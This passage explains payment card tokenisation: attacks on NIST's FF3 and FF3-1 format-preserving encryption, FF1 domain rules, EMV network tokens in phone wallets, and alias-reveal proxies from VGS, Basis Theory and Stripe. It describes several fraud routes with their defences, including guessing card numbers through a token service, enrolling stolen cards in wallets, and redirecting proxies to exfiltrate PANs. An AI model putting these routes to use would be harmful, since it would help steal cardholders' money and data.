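In February 2019, NIST published a draft revision that replaced FF3 with FF3-1, which shortened the tweak from 64 bits to 56 so that an attacker could no longer flip the bits needed for the attack. Durak and Vaudenay had suggested 48 bits, but according to Dworkin and Mouha, FF3's designers worked out the 56-bit version in consultation with them. The draft also made the recommended minimum domain size of one million a requirement for both methods, in response to the attacks on small domains.

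The larger domain did not protect FF3-1 for long. Beyne's *Linear Cryptanalysis of FF3-1 and FEA* (2021) describes an attack that works at the new six-digit minimum. FF3-1 uses one half of the tweak in even-numbered rounds and the other half in odd-numbered rounds, so an attacker can keep the round function the same in every second round by fixing one half and varying the other. With six digits, that function has only 1,000 possible inputs, and some outputs occur more often than others.

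This leaves a pattern in the left halves of the ciphertexts. If someone encrypts one message under millions of tweaks, some left halves appear more often than others. A second message with the same right half produces nearly the same distribution, shifted by the difference between the two messages' left halves. An attacker who knows one message can therefore calculate the left half of the other.

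This attack takes about 17 million encryptions (2^24) for an advantage of 0.1, which means that the attacker can draw up a shortlist of candidates that is ten percentage points more likely to include the right one than a random shortlist of the same length. With about 134 million encryptions, the advantage rises to 0.6. On the hotel guest's card, a successful attack would recover the 345 but not the 678. Recovering the right half as well would take roughly 30 billion encryptions at this domain size. Beyne confirmed the attacks by experiment and considered them a practical concern for users of the standard.

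Like the earlier attacks, this one is impractical against card tokens, because no ordinary database contains 17 million encryptions of one card number. It also doesn't reveal the key. But NIST approves a cipher for every use that the rules permit, and some of those uses vary the tweak constantly. The attack doesn't work on FF1 because FF1 uses the whole tweak in every round.

Beyne had told NIST about the attack before submitting the paper. On 3 February 2025, NIST released a second public draft that removes FF3 and does not bring back FF3-1, leaving FF1 as the only method. FF1 requires radix^minlen ≥ 1,000,000, where radix is the number of different characters (ten for digits) and minlen is the length of the shortest input accepted. For a domain of that size, Dworkin and Mouha cite an estimate that recovering one message from FF1 would take at least 2^77 pieces of data, which is infeasible.

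Comments on the draft closed in April 2025, but in April 2026 NIST's website still showed the March 2016 edition as the only final version. FF3 therefore remains in the edition formally in force, even though NIST has discouraged its use and proposed to remove it. A vendor can still truthfully say that its FF3 product follows a published NIST standard.

### How many digits are left to encrypt

A 16-digit card number has 10^16 possible values, but a merchant that keeps some digits readable encrypts only the rest, which have fewer possible values. The check digit reduces the number of valid candidates further, by a factor of ten.

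| Card and digits kept | Digits encrypted | Possible values | Values that pass the check | FF1 minimum of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 digits, last four kept | 12 | 10^12 | 10^11 | Meets it easily |
| 16 digits, first six and last four kept | 6 | 10^6 | 10^5 | Meets it exactly |
| 15 digits, first six and last four kept | 5 | 10^5 | 10^4 | Ten times too small |
| 16 digits, first eight and last four kept | 4 | 10^4 | 10^3 | A hundred times too small |

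The common practice of keeping the first six and last four digits exactly meets the minimum for 16-digit cards. A hotel using it would therefore break the rule when a guest presents a 15-digit American Express card. The card industry has also been extending the issuer's identifier from six digits to eight. A merchant that wants to keep recognising the issuing bank may therefore start to keep the first eight digits, which would put even a 16-digit card below the minimum.

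NIST's formula counts every string of digits that the cipher accepts, whether or not it could be a real card number. The six-digit case therefore complies even though only 100,000 of the million values pass the check. If the merchant also wants every token to pass the check, the system might encrypt five digits and calculate the sixth. Encrypting only five digits would shrink the domain to 100,000 and break the rule.

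The payments industry has been more tolerant of small domains. Its standard for FPE, ANSI X9.124, envisaged domains as small as two decimal digits, according to Hoang, Tessaro and Trieu. After the first attacks, a draft update suggested encrypting small values twice.

With so few digits hidden, guessing is a more immediate threat than cryptanalysis. Even at four digits, the attack of Bellare and colleagues would need about 10^16 examples to recover a message from FF1. But a thief who can see the first eight and last four digits has only 1,000 possible card numbers to try. If the thief can send card numbers to the token service, and the service always returns the same token for the same card, it takes at most 1,000 requests to find the card number that produces the stolen token. If only the first six and last four digits are visible, the thief would need up to 100,000 requests.

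A random token does not protect against this if it keeps the same digits and the vault answers the same requests. The merchant has to keep fewer digits or limit who can create tokens and how fast.

### Where FPE still makes sense

The usual argument for FPE is that old software is hard to change. Dworkin and Mouha point out that a database application may not accept a field with a different length or format. Ericsson's *Comments on NIST 800-38G* (2025) call FPE very useful for data in old databases and protocols that would otherwise need complex and costly changes. This is a good reason to prefer FPE to ordinary encryption, but it does little to favor FPE over a vault, because a random token can also have any format.

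The better argument for FPE is that it needs no central database. A company that takes cards in thirty countries doesn't have to keep thirty copies of a vault in sync, and an outage at one site doesn't stop the others from creating or reading tokens. But every site that creates or reads tokens must have access to the key. The company therefore has to keep the key in hardware that performs the encryption without releasing the key, and has to plan for eventually replacing it and converting every token. The tokens also stay in scope for PCI DSS, because the company has access to the key.

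The choice of cipher matters just as much, and a vendor's private design is not necessarily safer than FF3. Hoang, Tessaro and Trieu also broke a version of DTP, a method that Protegrity used in its products. DTP encrypted each digit by adding a number derived from a random-looking byte. When a byte's 256 possible values are divided by ten, each remainder from 0 to 5 occurs 26 times, but each from 6 to 9 occurs only 25 times, so the added numbers were slightly more likely to be low. An attacker who saw one message encrypted under enough tweaks could recover it without knowing any other message, even in a large domain. The attack did not work against a version with an optional extra step before encryption. Protegrity confirmed in 2018 that a variant was still in use and that it was moving customers to FF1.

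A company that uses FF1 must still make sure that even the shortest number it encrypts has at least a million possible values, and it must use a tweak that differs from card to card. The card's unencrypted digits are a convenient tweak because the system already has them when it decrypts. The software must also calculate correctly. The cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher found that floating-point arithmetic, which rounds large numbers, had caused a bug in an earlier version of Bouncy Castle, a widely used encryption library. NIST's draft now forbids such arithmetic in FF1.

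FF1 also provides no way to distinguish a genuine token from an invented one. A vault rejects a token it never issued, but FF1 will decrypt any six digits into another six, and one time in ten the resulting card number will pass the check-digit test. A mistyped token could therefore decrypt to someone else's PAN. Dworkin and Mouha suggest adding a fixed run of zeros before encryption where the field has room, so that a made-up token will probably decrypt to something without the zeros. An old 16-digit field has no room, so the company has to check the token against its own records before it charges the card.

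Companies that accept these conditions now depend on a single algorithm, FF1. Ericsson asked NIST to hold a competition for new FPE methods because FF2 and FF3 had both failed. If someone finds a comparable fault in FF1, its users will have no other NIST-approved method to switch to, and thieves will still have any tokens they have already copied.

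## Network tokens in phone wallets and stored-card payments

The tokens described so far are safe to lose only if a thief can neither turn them back into card numbers nor submit them for payment. The card networks instead designed network tokens to start payments, which makes them high-value tokens. A network token's safety depends on domain restrictions, which can limit it to one phone, one merchant or, more recently, one AI shopping agent. If someone copies the token and tries to use it elsewhere, the payment should be declined.

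### Who issues a network token

Under EMVCo's 2014 framework, a token service provider issues each token at the request of a token requestor, such as a wallet company or a merchant. Requestors have to register with the provider, which gives them an ID number to include with every request.

Berlin Group's *Tokenisation* (2016) explains that providers distinguish these tokens from real card numbers by using reserved ranges of leading digits, which payment companies flag in the tables they use to recognise cards.

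Before creating a token, the provider needs to know whether the person adding the card is the cardholder. It usually leaves this check to the issuer, which already knows its customer. The 2014 version of the framework recorded the result as an assurance level. The 2017 revision replaced the level with a code for the type of check and who carried it out, which companies can use to calculate a risk score, according to Pandy and Crowe. The code is more useful than the level because an issuer that discovers a weakness in one kind of check can find the tokens that relied on it.

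The 2017 revision also expanded support for online shopping. It introduced the token user, a merchant that accepts tokens requested by another company, such as an online wallet. It also made a "token programme" responsible for setting the rules. Whoever brings tokens into a payment system runs this programme.

The card networks' token services gained US competitors in late 2017, when The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, announced a rival service and the processor First Data launched one. A bank or merchant could then get tokens for several networks through a single connection. But US payments still had to pass through the networks, so each outside provider had to give them a copy of its table of tokens and PANs, which created more copies of the most sensitive data.

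### Paying with a phone

Suppose the hotel guest from the earlier example adds the card ending in 9010 to a phone wallet. EMVCo's *EMV® Payment Tokenisation A Guide to Use Cases* (2023) describes the process. The guest types the PAN into the wallet app, and the wallet company sends it to the token service provider. The provider asks the issuer to check the guest's identity. If the issuer is satisfied, the provider creates a token, say one ending in 4417, and sends it to the wallet company. The wallet app stores the token in the phone's secure element, a tamper-resistant chip that also holds a secret key for computing cryptograms.

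That evening the guest pays $40 in the hotel restaurant:

1. The guest unlocks the phone and holds it against the terminal, which sends it the details of the payment.
2. The phone uses its key to compute a cryptogram and gives the terminal the token and the cryptogram.
3. The hotel sends both to its acquirer, along with the amount and a code for a contactless payment. The acquirer passes the request to the network.
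4. The token service provider checks the cryptogram and the restrictions on the token, then looks up the PAN.
5. The issuer receives the PAN, checks the guest's account and approves the payment.
6. The approval returns to the hotel, which has only ever seen the token.

The cryptogram ties the token to a single payment. In a standard EMV chip payment, the inputs normally include the amount, the currency, the date, an unpredictable number from the terminal and a counter that the chip advances each time, though the exact list depends on the network. If someone changes $40 to $400 in transit, the cryptogram no longer matches the request. If someone sends the same request twice, the repeated counter value exposes the duplicate. Signed API requests use the same idea.

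Suppose a thief's software on the hotel's network captures the token and its cryptogram, much as programs copied card data at Heartland. If the thief types the token into an online shop's payment page, the provider rejects the request because it carries the code for an online payment. If the thief loads the token onto another phone, that phone cannot compute a new cryptogram because it lacks the key. The captured cryptogram will not work either, because the guest has already used it.

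A phone token's domain can be wider than in this example. EMVCo notes that the same token may also work for purchases inside apps on the phone. The provider then has to accept more than one type of payment, and relies more on the cryptogram to show that the request came from the right device.

### Paying with a stored card

The guest also saves the card on the hotel's website. This time the hotel is the token requestor. It receives the PAN, sends it to the token service provider and gets back a different token, say one ending in 8052. The hotel stores the token and discards the PAN, but its website still shows "9010" so the guest can recognise the card.

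The hotel can request this token without the guest present, so a merchant with an old database of PANs can request tokens in bulk. The 2023 guide covers this case, according to Worthington, who chairs EMVCo's tokenisation working group.

When the guest books another room, the hotel retrieves the token and sends it with the amount, a code for an online payment and the hotel's merchant identifier. The provider checks that the token belongs to this merchant and that the payment is online. It then swaps the token for the PAN and passes the request to the issuer.

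A stored-card payment may have no cryptogram, because the guest's phone takes no part in it. The 2017 framework makes cryptograms optional for stored cards and, as Pandy and Crowe point out, does not specify where they come from. A merchant typically gets one from the token service provider. Some providers require a cryptogram for the first payment but not for later ones, and EMVCo's worked example does not use one.

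Without a cryptogram, the token's safety depends on checks of the merchant identifier and the payment type. These stop a thief who copies the hotel's tokens and tries them at another shop. But a thief who takes over the booking system can send charges through the hotel's own connection that pass both checks. Adding a cryptogram would not help much if the thief also controlled the software that requests it. The hotel's storage token has the same weakness.

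Other online tokens have wider or narrower domains. An online wallet can use one token at many merchants, which suits small shops that don't want to become token requestors, but a stolen copy of that token could be used in more places. For a guest checkout, where the shop does not keep the customer's card, the token covers a single purchase and any later charges the merchant makes for that purchase.

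### Where the card number reappears

The processor swaps the hotel's storage token for the card number (PAN) before it contacts the network, so a thief inside the processor could still collect card numbers. If the hotel uses a network token, the processor handles only that token, and the token service provider later looks up the PAN.

| | Storage token | Network token on a phone | Network token stored by the hotel |
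|---|---|---|---|
| Who first receives the PAN | The hotel | The wallet company | The hotel |
| Who swaps the token for the PAN | The processor | The token service provider | The token service provider |
| What the processor sends to the network | The PAN | The token | The token |
| What limits a stolen copy | The processor accepts it only from the hotel | The cryptogram and the payment type | The merchant identifier, the payment type and sometimes a cryptogram |
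| When the issuer replaces the card | The vault needs the new PAN | The provider links the token to the new PAN | The provider links the token to the new PAN |

The phone's advantage is clearest when the PAN is captured. With either kind of stored token, the hotel must receive the PAN once, and malicious software on its website could copy it then. When the guest pays by phone, the hotel never receives the PAN. The wallet company receives it, but only when the guest adds the card.

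Merchants can combine the two systems. EMVCo's *EMV® Payment Tokenisation* describes network tokens as compatible with acquirers' own tokens, so the hotel could keep its storage token while the processor's vault held a network token instead of the PAN.

The number on the plastic card, the PAN, remains usable under both systems. Pandy and Crowe warn that a merchant with storage tokens still faces fraud from PANs stolen elsewhere. A merchant with network tokens faces the same risk as long as issuers also accept the PAN, because domain restrictions apply only to the token and don't stop a thief who has the PAN.

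### One reference for several tokens

Network tokens made it harder for merchants to recognise customers. The hotel guest now has a card ending in 9010, a phone token ending in 4417 and a website token ending in 8052, and the hotel can't tell from the numbers that all three belong to the same account.

Having a different token for the same card on each device causes trouble with refunds. In an example from Pandy and Crowe, a man buys something with his phone, and his wife returns it without a receipt. Her phone has the same card under a different token, so the shop cannot find the purchase and typically offers store credit instead of a refund. Public transport has a similar problem when a passenger taps in with a phone and out with the plastic card.

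In January 2016, EMVCo announced the payment account reference (PAR), a value shared by a card's primary account number (PAN) and all its tokens. It cannot reveal the PAN or start a payment on its own, according to Finextra's *EMVCo updates payment tokenisation specification to introduce ‘Payment Account Reference’*. A merchant such as a hotel can receive the PAR with the payment response or request it separately, and a phone can supply it to the terminal.

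The Payment Account Reference (PAR) gives merchants a way to refer to a card account, which they had previously wanted from the primary account number (PAN), but it cannot be used to make a payment. It is still sensitive, because anyone with records from two merchants could use it to match their customers. EMVCo lists fraud screening and money-laundering checks among the PAR's uses, and both depend on linking payments in this way.

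The networks required acquirers to be able to pass the PAR to merchants by October 2017. Pandy and Crowe found that merchants welcomed the idea but that industry interest seemed to have declined. Some merchants had already found their own solutions, such as identifying loyalty members by phone number.

### Lost phones and replacement cards

If the guest loses the phone, the issuer can disable the phone's token while the plastic card and the token on the hotel's website continue to work. In EMVCo's example, the guest calls the issuer, which asks the token service provider to suspend the token. The provider updates its vault and then notifies the wallet company, which sends an instruction to the phone. If the phone isn't found, the issuer has the token deleted in the same way. To pay with a new phone, the guest must add the card again and pass another identity check.

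EMVCo assumes that the lost phone is still connected. But the provider marks the token as suspended before it contacts the wallet company, so it should be able to reject payments even if the phone is off.

When the issuer replaces a card, it sends the new PAN to the provider, which links the existing tokens to it. The hotel receives the new last four digits to show on its website, and the guest's next booking goes through as usual. The PAR can also carry over to the new PAN if the assigning company's rules allow it.

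With network tokens, a customer whose card number leaks at one shop no longer has to update it for every subscription and at every other shop that stores the card. But the provider cannot tell from the new card number alone whether each old token belongs to the customer.

### Evidence on approvals and adoption

According to Pandy and Crowe, issuers reported higher approval rates as the use of network tokens grew. Their study drew on interviews with issuers, card networks, merchants and processors, among other sources. The claim is plausible because a token that still works after a card is replaced avoids one common cause of declined payments. However, the study gives no figures, and the interviews cannot show how large the effect is.

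EMVCo, which the card networks own, also claims that network tokens reduce the number of cards issuers have to replace and make merchants less likely targets, but it provides no data for either claim. Even a measured difference between token and PAN payments would be hard to interpret, because tokens often belong to customers who have passed an identity check, and the merchants that adopt them may already have better fraud controls. A fair test would compare similar payments at the same merchants and count fraud from cards added to the wrong person's wallet as a cost of the token system.

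Adoption was uneven in 2018, when Pandy and Crowe were writing. The largest American issuers supported network tokens in shops and for stored cards, but smaller banks and credit unions often lacked the capability or had no plans to add it. Some large merchants were converting their stored cards, while many had not decided. Wallets have spread since then. *In Wallet We Trust*, a 2024 USENIX Security paper by Anwar, Hussain and Raza, cites a forecast that the number of digital wallet users will grow from 3.4 billion in 2022 to more than 5.2 billion in 2026. The forecast does not show how many payments use network tokens.

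### A stolen card in a thief's wallet

A thief who steals a card can try to add it to a wallet on the thief's own phone. If the identity check doesn't stop this, the provider issues a genuine token to the wrong person. Every later check then passes, because the token is on the device it was issued to, the phone computes a valid cryptogram, and the thief's own fingerprint unlocks the phone.

Anwar and colleagues tested this with their own cards and accounts, playing both thief and victim. They assumed that the thief adds the card before the victim notices the loss and locks it. They found that the bank let the wallet choose how to check the customer's identity. For the same Bank of America card, PayPal asked only for a billing address, while Apple Pay offered a code by text or email, or a phone call. The phone call was weaker than it appeared, because the bank's automated line asked for a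 date of birth and the last four digits of a Social Security number, which a thief can often find in online databases.

The evidence is weaker for codes sent by text, which were the only verification Apple Pay accepted for a Chase card. Anwar and colleagues cited earlier research on the weaknesses of such codes to argue that a thief could get past this check too.

The next question was whether the victim could stop the thief by locking the card in the bank's app. The researchers tested cards from six large American issuers:

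| Issuer | Physical card after locking | One-time wallet payments | Recurring wallet payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Express, Chase, Discover | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Bank of America, Citi, US Bank | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |

The researchers bought goods at Walmart and Target with locked American Express and Chase cards. Payments of under a dollar and payments of more than $500 both went through. The researchers waited up to a week after locking the cards and got the same result.

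The researchers also got around Citi's block on one-time payments with locked cards. They added a Citi card to the attacker's wallet, locked the card and used the wallet to rent a car through Turo. Turo labelled the payment as recurring, and Citi approved it. The researchers used the same method to buy a $25 gift card and $179 AirPods from Apple. Citi had apparently relied on the merchant's label without checking whether the purchase looked like a subscription.

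The most troubling result was that the attacker's tokens for the American Express and Chase credit cards kept working after the victim reported the cards stolen and the banks issued new ones. The attacker's wallet automatically received each replacement card's last four digits, and the attacker could spend money from the account before the new card reached the victim by post. For a Chase debit card, the wallet reported that the card could no longer be used.

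In *Human-in-the-loop for Secure Digital Wallet Transactions*, Anwar (2024) links this to EMVCo's guidance that tokens should move to the new PAN "without any involvement from the Cardholder". EMVCo gives the example of a card stored by a merchant, but says the same process applies to all uses of network tokens. The update that lets a subscription continue after a card is replaced can therefore also let a thief keep paying from a phone wallet.

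The attacks worked on particular cards in these experiments, which did not measure how often thieves succeed. The banks may have changed their systems since. The researchers reported their findings to all the banks and wallet companies in April 2023, and Chase, Citi and Google acknowledged that the attacks were possible under certain conditions. When the researchers followed up in February 2024, Chase, Citi and Discover said the attacks no longer worked. Chase said it had added fraud detection and limits on transactions, while Citi and Discover did not disclose what they had changed. Google was still working with banks on the problems in Google Pay. American Express, Bank of America, US Bank, Apple and PayPal had not replied.

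Anwar and colleagues propose that the bank choose the strongest identity check it can support, such as approval in its own app. They also want banks to check the customer's identity again after a card is lost or locked, and to compare supposedly recurring payments with the amount and schedule the customer agreed to. They did not build or test these measures.

An approval request in the bank's app seems the most useful of these, because it stops the thief before a token exists. It is also less convenient, particularly for customers who don't have the app or have lost the phone it runs on. A second check after a theft would limit the damage when the first fails, but applying it to every token would interrupt the subscriptions that automatic updates are meant to keep running.

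When a customer loses a phone, issuers can already suspend its token and leave the others active. When a customer reports a stolen card, the issuer could similarly suspend any phone token created since the customer last had the card and ask the customer to confirm the older ones. The hotel's token could move to the new PAN as before.

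## Data-vault proxies that swap aliases for real values: VGS and Basis Theory

The hotel's processor accepts the hotel's storage tokens, and the card networks accept network tokens. Other companies the hotel deals with may accept neither and need the card number itself. If the hotel stores only aliases, someone has to replace the alias with the real number before the request reaches one of these companies. Data-vault companies do this with an alias-reveal proxy.

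### Why merchants still send card numbers

In *Forward API*, the payment processor Braintree gives several reasons for sending card details to other companies. A merchant may prefer an outside fraud-screening service to its processor's own. Loyalty schemes that link offers to a card typically have to send the full number to an issuer or a card network. Some business partners use a different processor. *Forward stored credentials* (2025), from the processor Checkout.com, also lists services that run an extra identity check on online shoppers.

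Suppose the hotel wants to send some of its payments through Checkout.com, which wouldn't recognize the hotel's aliases. The hotel could ask its vault for the card number and write the request itself, but its booking server would then handle PANs again. Very Good Security (VGS), a data-vault company, lets customers retrieve real values directly but disables this by default because it may expose sensitive data, according to VGS's *Alias*. Basis Theory's *What Is the Proxy?* presents the company's proxy as a way to use tokens without accessing the sensitive data. Both companies publish detailed developer instructions, which explain how the services should work but are not independent tests of them.

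### How the hotel gets its aliases

The hotel needs to get an alias without first receiving the PAN. VGS's *HTTPS Proxies* describes an inbound proxy that does this by standing in front of the hotel's server and receiving requests meant for it. When the guest types a card number into the booking page, the browser sends it to VGS. A filter selects the field that contains the number, such as `$.card-number` in VGS's *Inbound Route*, where `$` stands for the whole message. VGS stores the number, replaces it in the message with an alias and forwards the message to the hotel.

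An inbound proxy can also receive cards from business partners. If a travel agency sends bookings to the hotel, the hotel can give the agency a web address provided by Basis Theory. The hotel writes a short program that finds the card number in each booking and exchanges it for a token, and Basis Theory runs that program before forwarding the booking. According to Basis Theory's *Invoke Pre-Configured Proxy*, the hotel can let the agency use this address without a Basis Theory API key. Anyone who learns the address could then submit bookings, but the address alone would not let them read stored cards.

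VGS's *Aliases* lists 13 formats. Four of them show the main choices for card numbers:

| Format | Example from VGS | Can software tell it from a card number? |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | `tok_sandbox_` followed by random characters | Yes, from the letters |
| Same length, with the real first six and last four digits | 4111111111111111 becomes 4111119381251111 | No |
| Same length, with a wrong check digit | 7858402423279985 | Yes, by calculating the check digit |
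| 19 digits, starting with 99 | 4012888888881881 becomes 9914040119524511881 | Yes, from the first two digits |

An old booking system with a 16-digit card field would probably reject a generic alias. An alias that keeps the first six and last four digits fits the field and passes the check-digit test, but it also looks like a real card number, which concerned the PCI Council. The format that starts with 99 uses the council's later remedy, a reserved range of leading digits. It keeps only the first two and last four digits of the PAN, so the hotel cannot identify the issuing bank from the alias.

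VGS describes aliases as references to records in its vault, so they appear to be values it looks up rather than encrypted card numbers, although several of its format names begin with "FPE", which suggests format-preserving encryption. If the aliases are not encrypted card numbers, a flaw like the one in FF3 would not help a thief recover the PANs.

By default, VGS returns the same alias each time it receives the same value, according to VGS's *Vault Settings*. The hotel can therefore recognise a returning guest's card. If the hotel turns this setting off, the same card gets a new alias each time, and all the aliases work.

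The hotel must also choose how long VGS keeps each value. Persistent storage keeps a card number until the hotel deletes it. Volatile storage is for data that PCI DSS forbids merchants to keep after authorization, such as the security code (CVC). VGS's *Persistent And Volatile Storage* gives the default retention time for volatile data as one hour. An approval usually takes seconds, so the code may stay in the vault for most of an hour after it is no longer needed.

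### One request through VGS

The guest has just booked a room, and the hotel wants to send the card to Checkout.com. If the guest's invented card number were valid, VGS might have replaced it with the alias 4000127318419010. The hotel also has a generic alias for the security code. Its booking server prepares this message, shown here without the expiry date:

```json
{
  "number": "4000127318419010",
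  "cvc": "tok_live_8hVq3KxT2mRb7WnYc4Jd6P"
}
```

The server addresses the message to Checkout.com but sends it through VGS's outbound proxy. The address of the proxy, in the form given by VGS's *Outbound Routes*, is:

`https://<USERNAME>:<PASSWORD>@<VAULT_ID>.<ENVIRONMENT>.verygoodproxy.com:8443`

The vault ID identifies the hotel's vault, and the environment is either a sandbox for tests or the live service. VGS reveals nothing without the username and password.

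An ordinary proxy cannot read a message sent over HTTPS, because the sender encrypts it for the final recipient. VGS has to read the message to find the aliases, so the hotel installs a VGS certificate that makes the hotel's software accept an encrypted connection that ends at the proxy.

VGS then looks for a route, a set of rules that the hotel has created in its VGS dashboard. A workshop guide, also titled *Outbound Routes*, sets one up for Checkout.com. The route has an upstream host, the address to which VGS forwards requests. It also has two filters, which apply only if the message is in JSON, the format shown above, and its path is `/tokens`. The first filter has the operation REVEAL and the field `$.number`, so VGS looks up the alias in that field in persistent storage. The second does the same for `$.cvc`, but in volatile storage.

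VGS opens its own connection to Checkout.com and sends:

```json
{
  "number": "4000123456789010",
  "cvc": "123"
}
```

Checkout.com receives an ordinary payment message. Its reply goes back through VGS to the hotel.

If the guest's booking sits in a queue for two hours, the security code will have expired, and VGS will send the alias in the `cvc` field instead. The same happens if the hotel stores the code in volatile storage but sets the outbound filter to persistent. Checkout.com would presumably reject the request, and the cause might not be obvious to the hotel, although VGS records failed reveals in its monitoring data.

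VGS lets a message pass through untouched if no filter applies to it. If the developer mistypes the path `/tokens` in the first filter, Checkout.com will receive the alias 4000127318419010 as the card number. The alias has a real bank's leading digits and a correct check digit, so it could match another person's card. The wrong expiry date or security code would probably stop a payment, but a generic alias would avoid the risk because no processor could mistake it for a card number.

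### The same request through Basis Theory

Basis Theory needs no route for a simple request. Its *Invoke Ephemeral Proxy* describes a proxy configured entirely by the request. The hotel sends its message to `https://api.basistheory.com/proxy` with two extra headers (labelled lines that accompany the message). `BT-API-KEY` contains the hotel's Basis Theory key, and `BT-PROXY-URL` contains the destination, here Checkout.com's `/tokens` address.

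Basis Theory can store a whole card as one token, with the number, expiry date and security code inside it. The hotel marks the place for each value with an expression in double braces:

```text
{
  "number": "{{ 3f1c9a52-7d0e-4b86-9c41-e2a85d6b0f17 | json: '$.number' }}",
  "cvc": "{{ 3f1c9a52-7d0e-4b86-9c41-e2a85d6b0f17 | json: '$.cvc' }}"
}
```

The long string is the token's ID, and the rest of each expression selects one part of the card. Basis Theory evaluates the expressions and produces the same message that VGS sent:

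```json
{
  "number": "4000123456789010",
  "cvc": "123"
}
```

The hotel's encrypted connection ends at Basis Theory, which opens a new one to Checkout.com. Basis Theory therefore briefly has the whole message in readable form, including any API key for Checkout.com in the headers. It then returns Checkout.com's reply to the hotel unchanged except for an added header with Checkout.com's status code.

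The expressions can also change a value's format. Basis Theory's *Detokenization* shows how to remove the dashes from a Social Security number or shorten an expiry year to two digits. This matters because processors expect different formats, and the hotel cannot reformat a value it does not have.

Basis Theory handles errors more strictly than VGS does. If a token doesn't exist, Basis Theory rejects the request with an error that names the missing token. It also rejects the request if the token exists but the hotel's application lacks permission to use it. The destination doesn't receive an unreplaced expression in either case.

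A request can detokenize at most 20 tokens. That is ample for a payment, which needs one or two, but it would do little to stop a thief who can send many requests. With one card per token, 5,000 requests would cover 100,000 cards.

### How a caller can read the real value

An alias-reveal proxy keeps the card number from the hotel only if the receiving server doesn't send the number back. In VGS's own demonstration, the developer runs a command that sends a sample alias through the proxy to an echo service, a test server that returns whatever it receives. VGS replaces the alias with the real value on the way out, and the echo service returns that value, which appears on the developer's screen.

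The demonstration uses a sample vault, so it exposes no customer's data. But the developer used the proxy to retrieve the real values behind aliases, which is what VGS's direct retrieval endpoint does, and VGS disables that endpoint by default. Anyone who can use the proxy and find a destination that echoes its input can do the same.

With Basis Theory's ephemeral proxy, a thief could put the address of their own server in `BT-PROXY-URL` and collect the card numbers as they arrive, without needing to find an echo service. Basis Theory requires the destination to use HTTPS and a domain name rather than an IP address, but a thief can easily register a domain and get a certificate for it. A merchant that leaves this option open has trouble claiming that its server cannot retrieve PANs, which was one of the council's conditions for taking a system out of scope.

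A legitimate destination can also return card numbers. A payment service might quote an invalid number in an error message, and some services return card numbers in normal operation. In VGS's *Create Outbound Routes to 3rd-parties*, for example, the merchant issues its own cards through Stripe, and Stripe's reply contains the new card's number and security code.

The real value can also come back later through another field. Suppose a thief who controls the hotel's server puts the card number's expression in the cardholder name field. Basis Theory replaces expressions anywhere in the message, so the destination stores the card number as a name. A later request for the customer's record may return it in full, because services that mask card numbers often leave names readable. VGS's filter for Checkout.com would not reveal an alias in the name field, because it covers only `$.number`.

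### Fixing the destination, the fields and the reply

The most direct defence is to stop the caller from choosing the destination. The VGS route for Checkout.com does this by applying its filters only to requests for that host. A merchant can narrow the route further by limiting the path. The workshop's route for Stripe is looser because its filters use the pattern `(.*)`, which matches every path on Stripe's server.

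A VGS route can also be almost completely open. VGS's *Proxying Websites via Browser Settings* explains how to type aliases into a shop's checkout page in Firefox and have VGS replace them. The route has `(.*)` as its upstream host, so it accepts any website. The example uses test cards, but if a merchant left such a route in place with real cards, anyone with the proxy password could read them.

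VGS also lets a merchant tag stored values and restrict each class of data to particular destinations. If the tags don't permit a request, VGS finds the record but denies access. This resembles domain restriction for network tokens, except that the vault company enforces it before the real value leaves the vault.

Basis Theory's equivalent of a fixed route is the pre-configured proxy. The merchant sets the destination in advance and gives callers a key for that proxy, and Basis Theory ignores `BT-PROXY-URL` in these requests. However, ephemeral proxies remain available and require the same permission, so a thief with the hotel's API key could use one instead. To prevent this, the merchant also has to disable ephemeral proxies for its whole account, which Basis Theory allows.

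Even then, the caller can add to the fixed address, because Basis Theory appends any path in the caller's request. If the hotel sets the destination to `https://api.checkout.com`, a caller can reach every service under that address, so the hotel should include the full path. The caller can also put an expression in the wrong field. To prevent this, the merchant has to write its own code to check the fields, which a pre-configured proxy can run on each request.

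The proxy can also replace sensitive values in the reply. In the card-issuing example, VGS applies a REDACT filter to the reply, so the merchant receives aliases for the new card's number and security code. This works when the card number is in the expected field, but a filter for `$.number` would miss the same number in an error message. Basis Theory's pre-configured proxies can also run code on replies, but it is just as hard to predict where a number might appear.

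Other companies restrict the use of stored card data differently. Gr4vy, which connects merchants to several processors, allows any hostname in its test environment but requires merchants to have each production destination enabled. Developers can therefore test with an echo service without making one available for real cards. PCI Booking limits how many times a merchant may use a stored security code at each destination. In its example, the merchant can charge the card ten times and view the code three times. The quota limits how often a thief can repeat a misuse, but it doesn't prevent the first one.

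### Stripe's list of approved destinations

Stripe restricts forwarding more tightly. Stripe's *Forward card details to third-party API endpoints* describes a service for businesses with a dedicated Stripe account team. The merchant sends Stripe the ID of a stored card, the exact destination and the message the destination expects, with the card fields left blank. The merchant also lists the details Stripe should fill in, such as `card_number`. Stripe puts each detail in the field it has configured for that destination, so the merchant does not mark the place with an alias.

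Stripe forwards requests only to destinations on its supported list, which usually specifies a path as well as a host. For Checkout.com, the list contains only `/tokens` and `/payments`. A merchant that needs another destination has to ask Stripe to set it up.

Stripe also checks which account at the destination will receive the card. A list of addresses alone would not stop a thief from opening their own account at Checkout.com and sending the hotel's cards there. During setup, the merchant gives Stripe a hash of its API key for the destination, a short value computed from the key that cannot practically be turned back into it. According to Stripe's *Forwarding Request*, Stripe then verifies each request against the credentials from setup. The thief's key would presumably fail this check.

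Before returning the reply, Stripe removes the card data it identifies. In its example, the record of the request shows 424242******4242 in place of the card number. But automatic redaction might miss a number that the destination has encoded or split across two fields. In *Forward card details to your own token vault*, Stripe tells merchants not to include sensitive fields in their vault's reply, because Stripe will return that reply to the caller.

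Stripe's control ends when the card reaches the destination. VGS and Basis Theory are on the list, so a merchant can copy cards from Stripe's vault into either one. From then on, that company's settings determine where the card can go. For a merchant's own vault, Stripe requires a fixed address and annual proof of PCI compliance.

Stripe is also stricter than VGS with security codes. Both expire a code after a limited time, but Stripe also expires it once the merchant has used it in a forwarding request.

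| | VGS with a narrow route | Basis Theory, ephemeral | Basis Theory, pre-configured | Stripe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the destination | The merchant, in advance | The caller, in each request | The merchant, in advance, though the caller can extend the path | The merchant, from addresses that Stripe has approved |
| Where the real value can go | Fields named in the filter | Wherever the caller puts an expression | Wherever the caller puts an expression, unless the merchant's code prevents it | Card fields that Stripe has configured |
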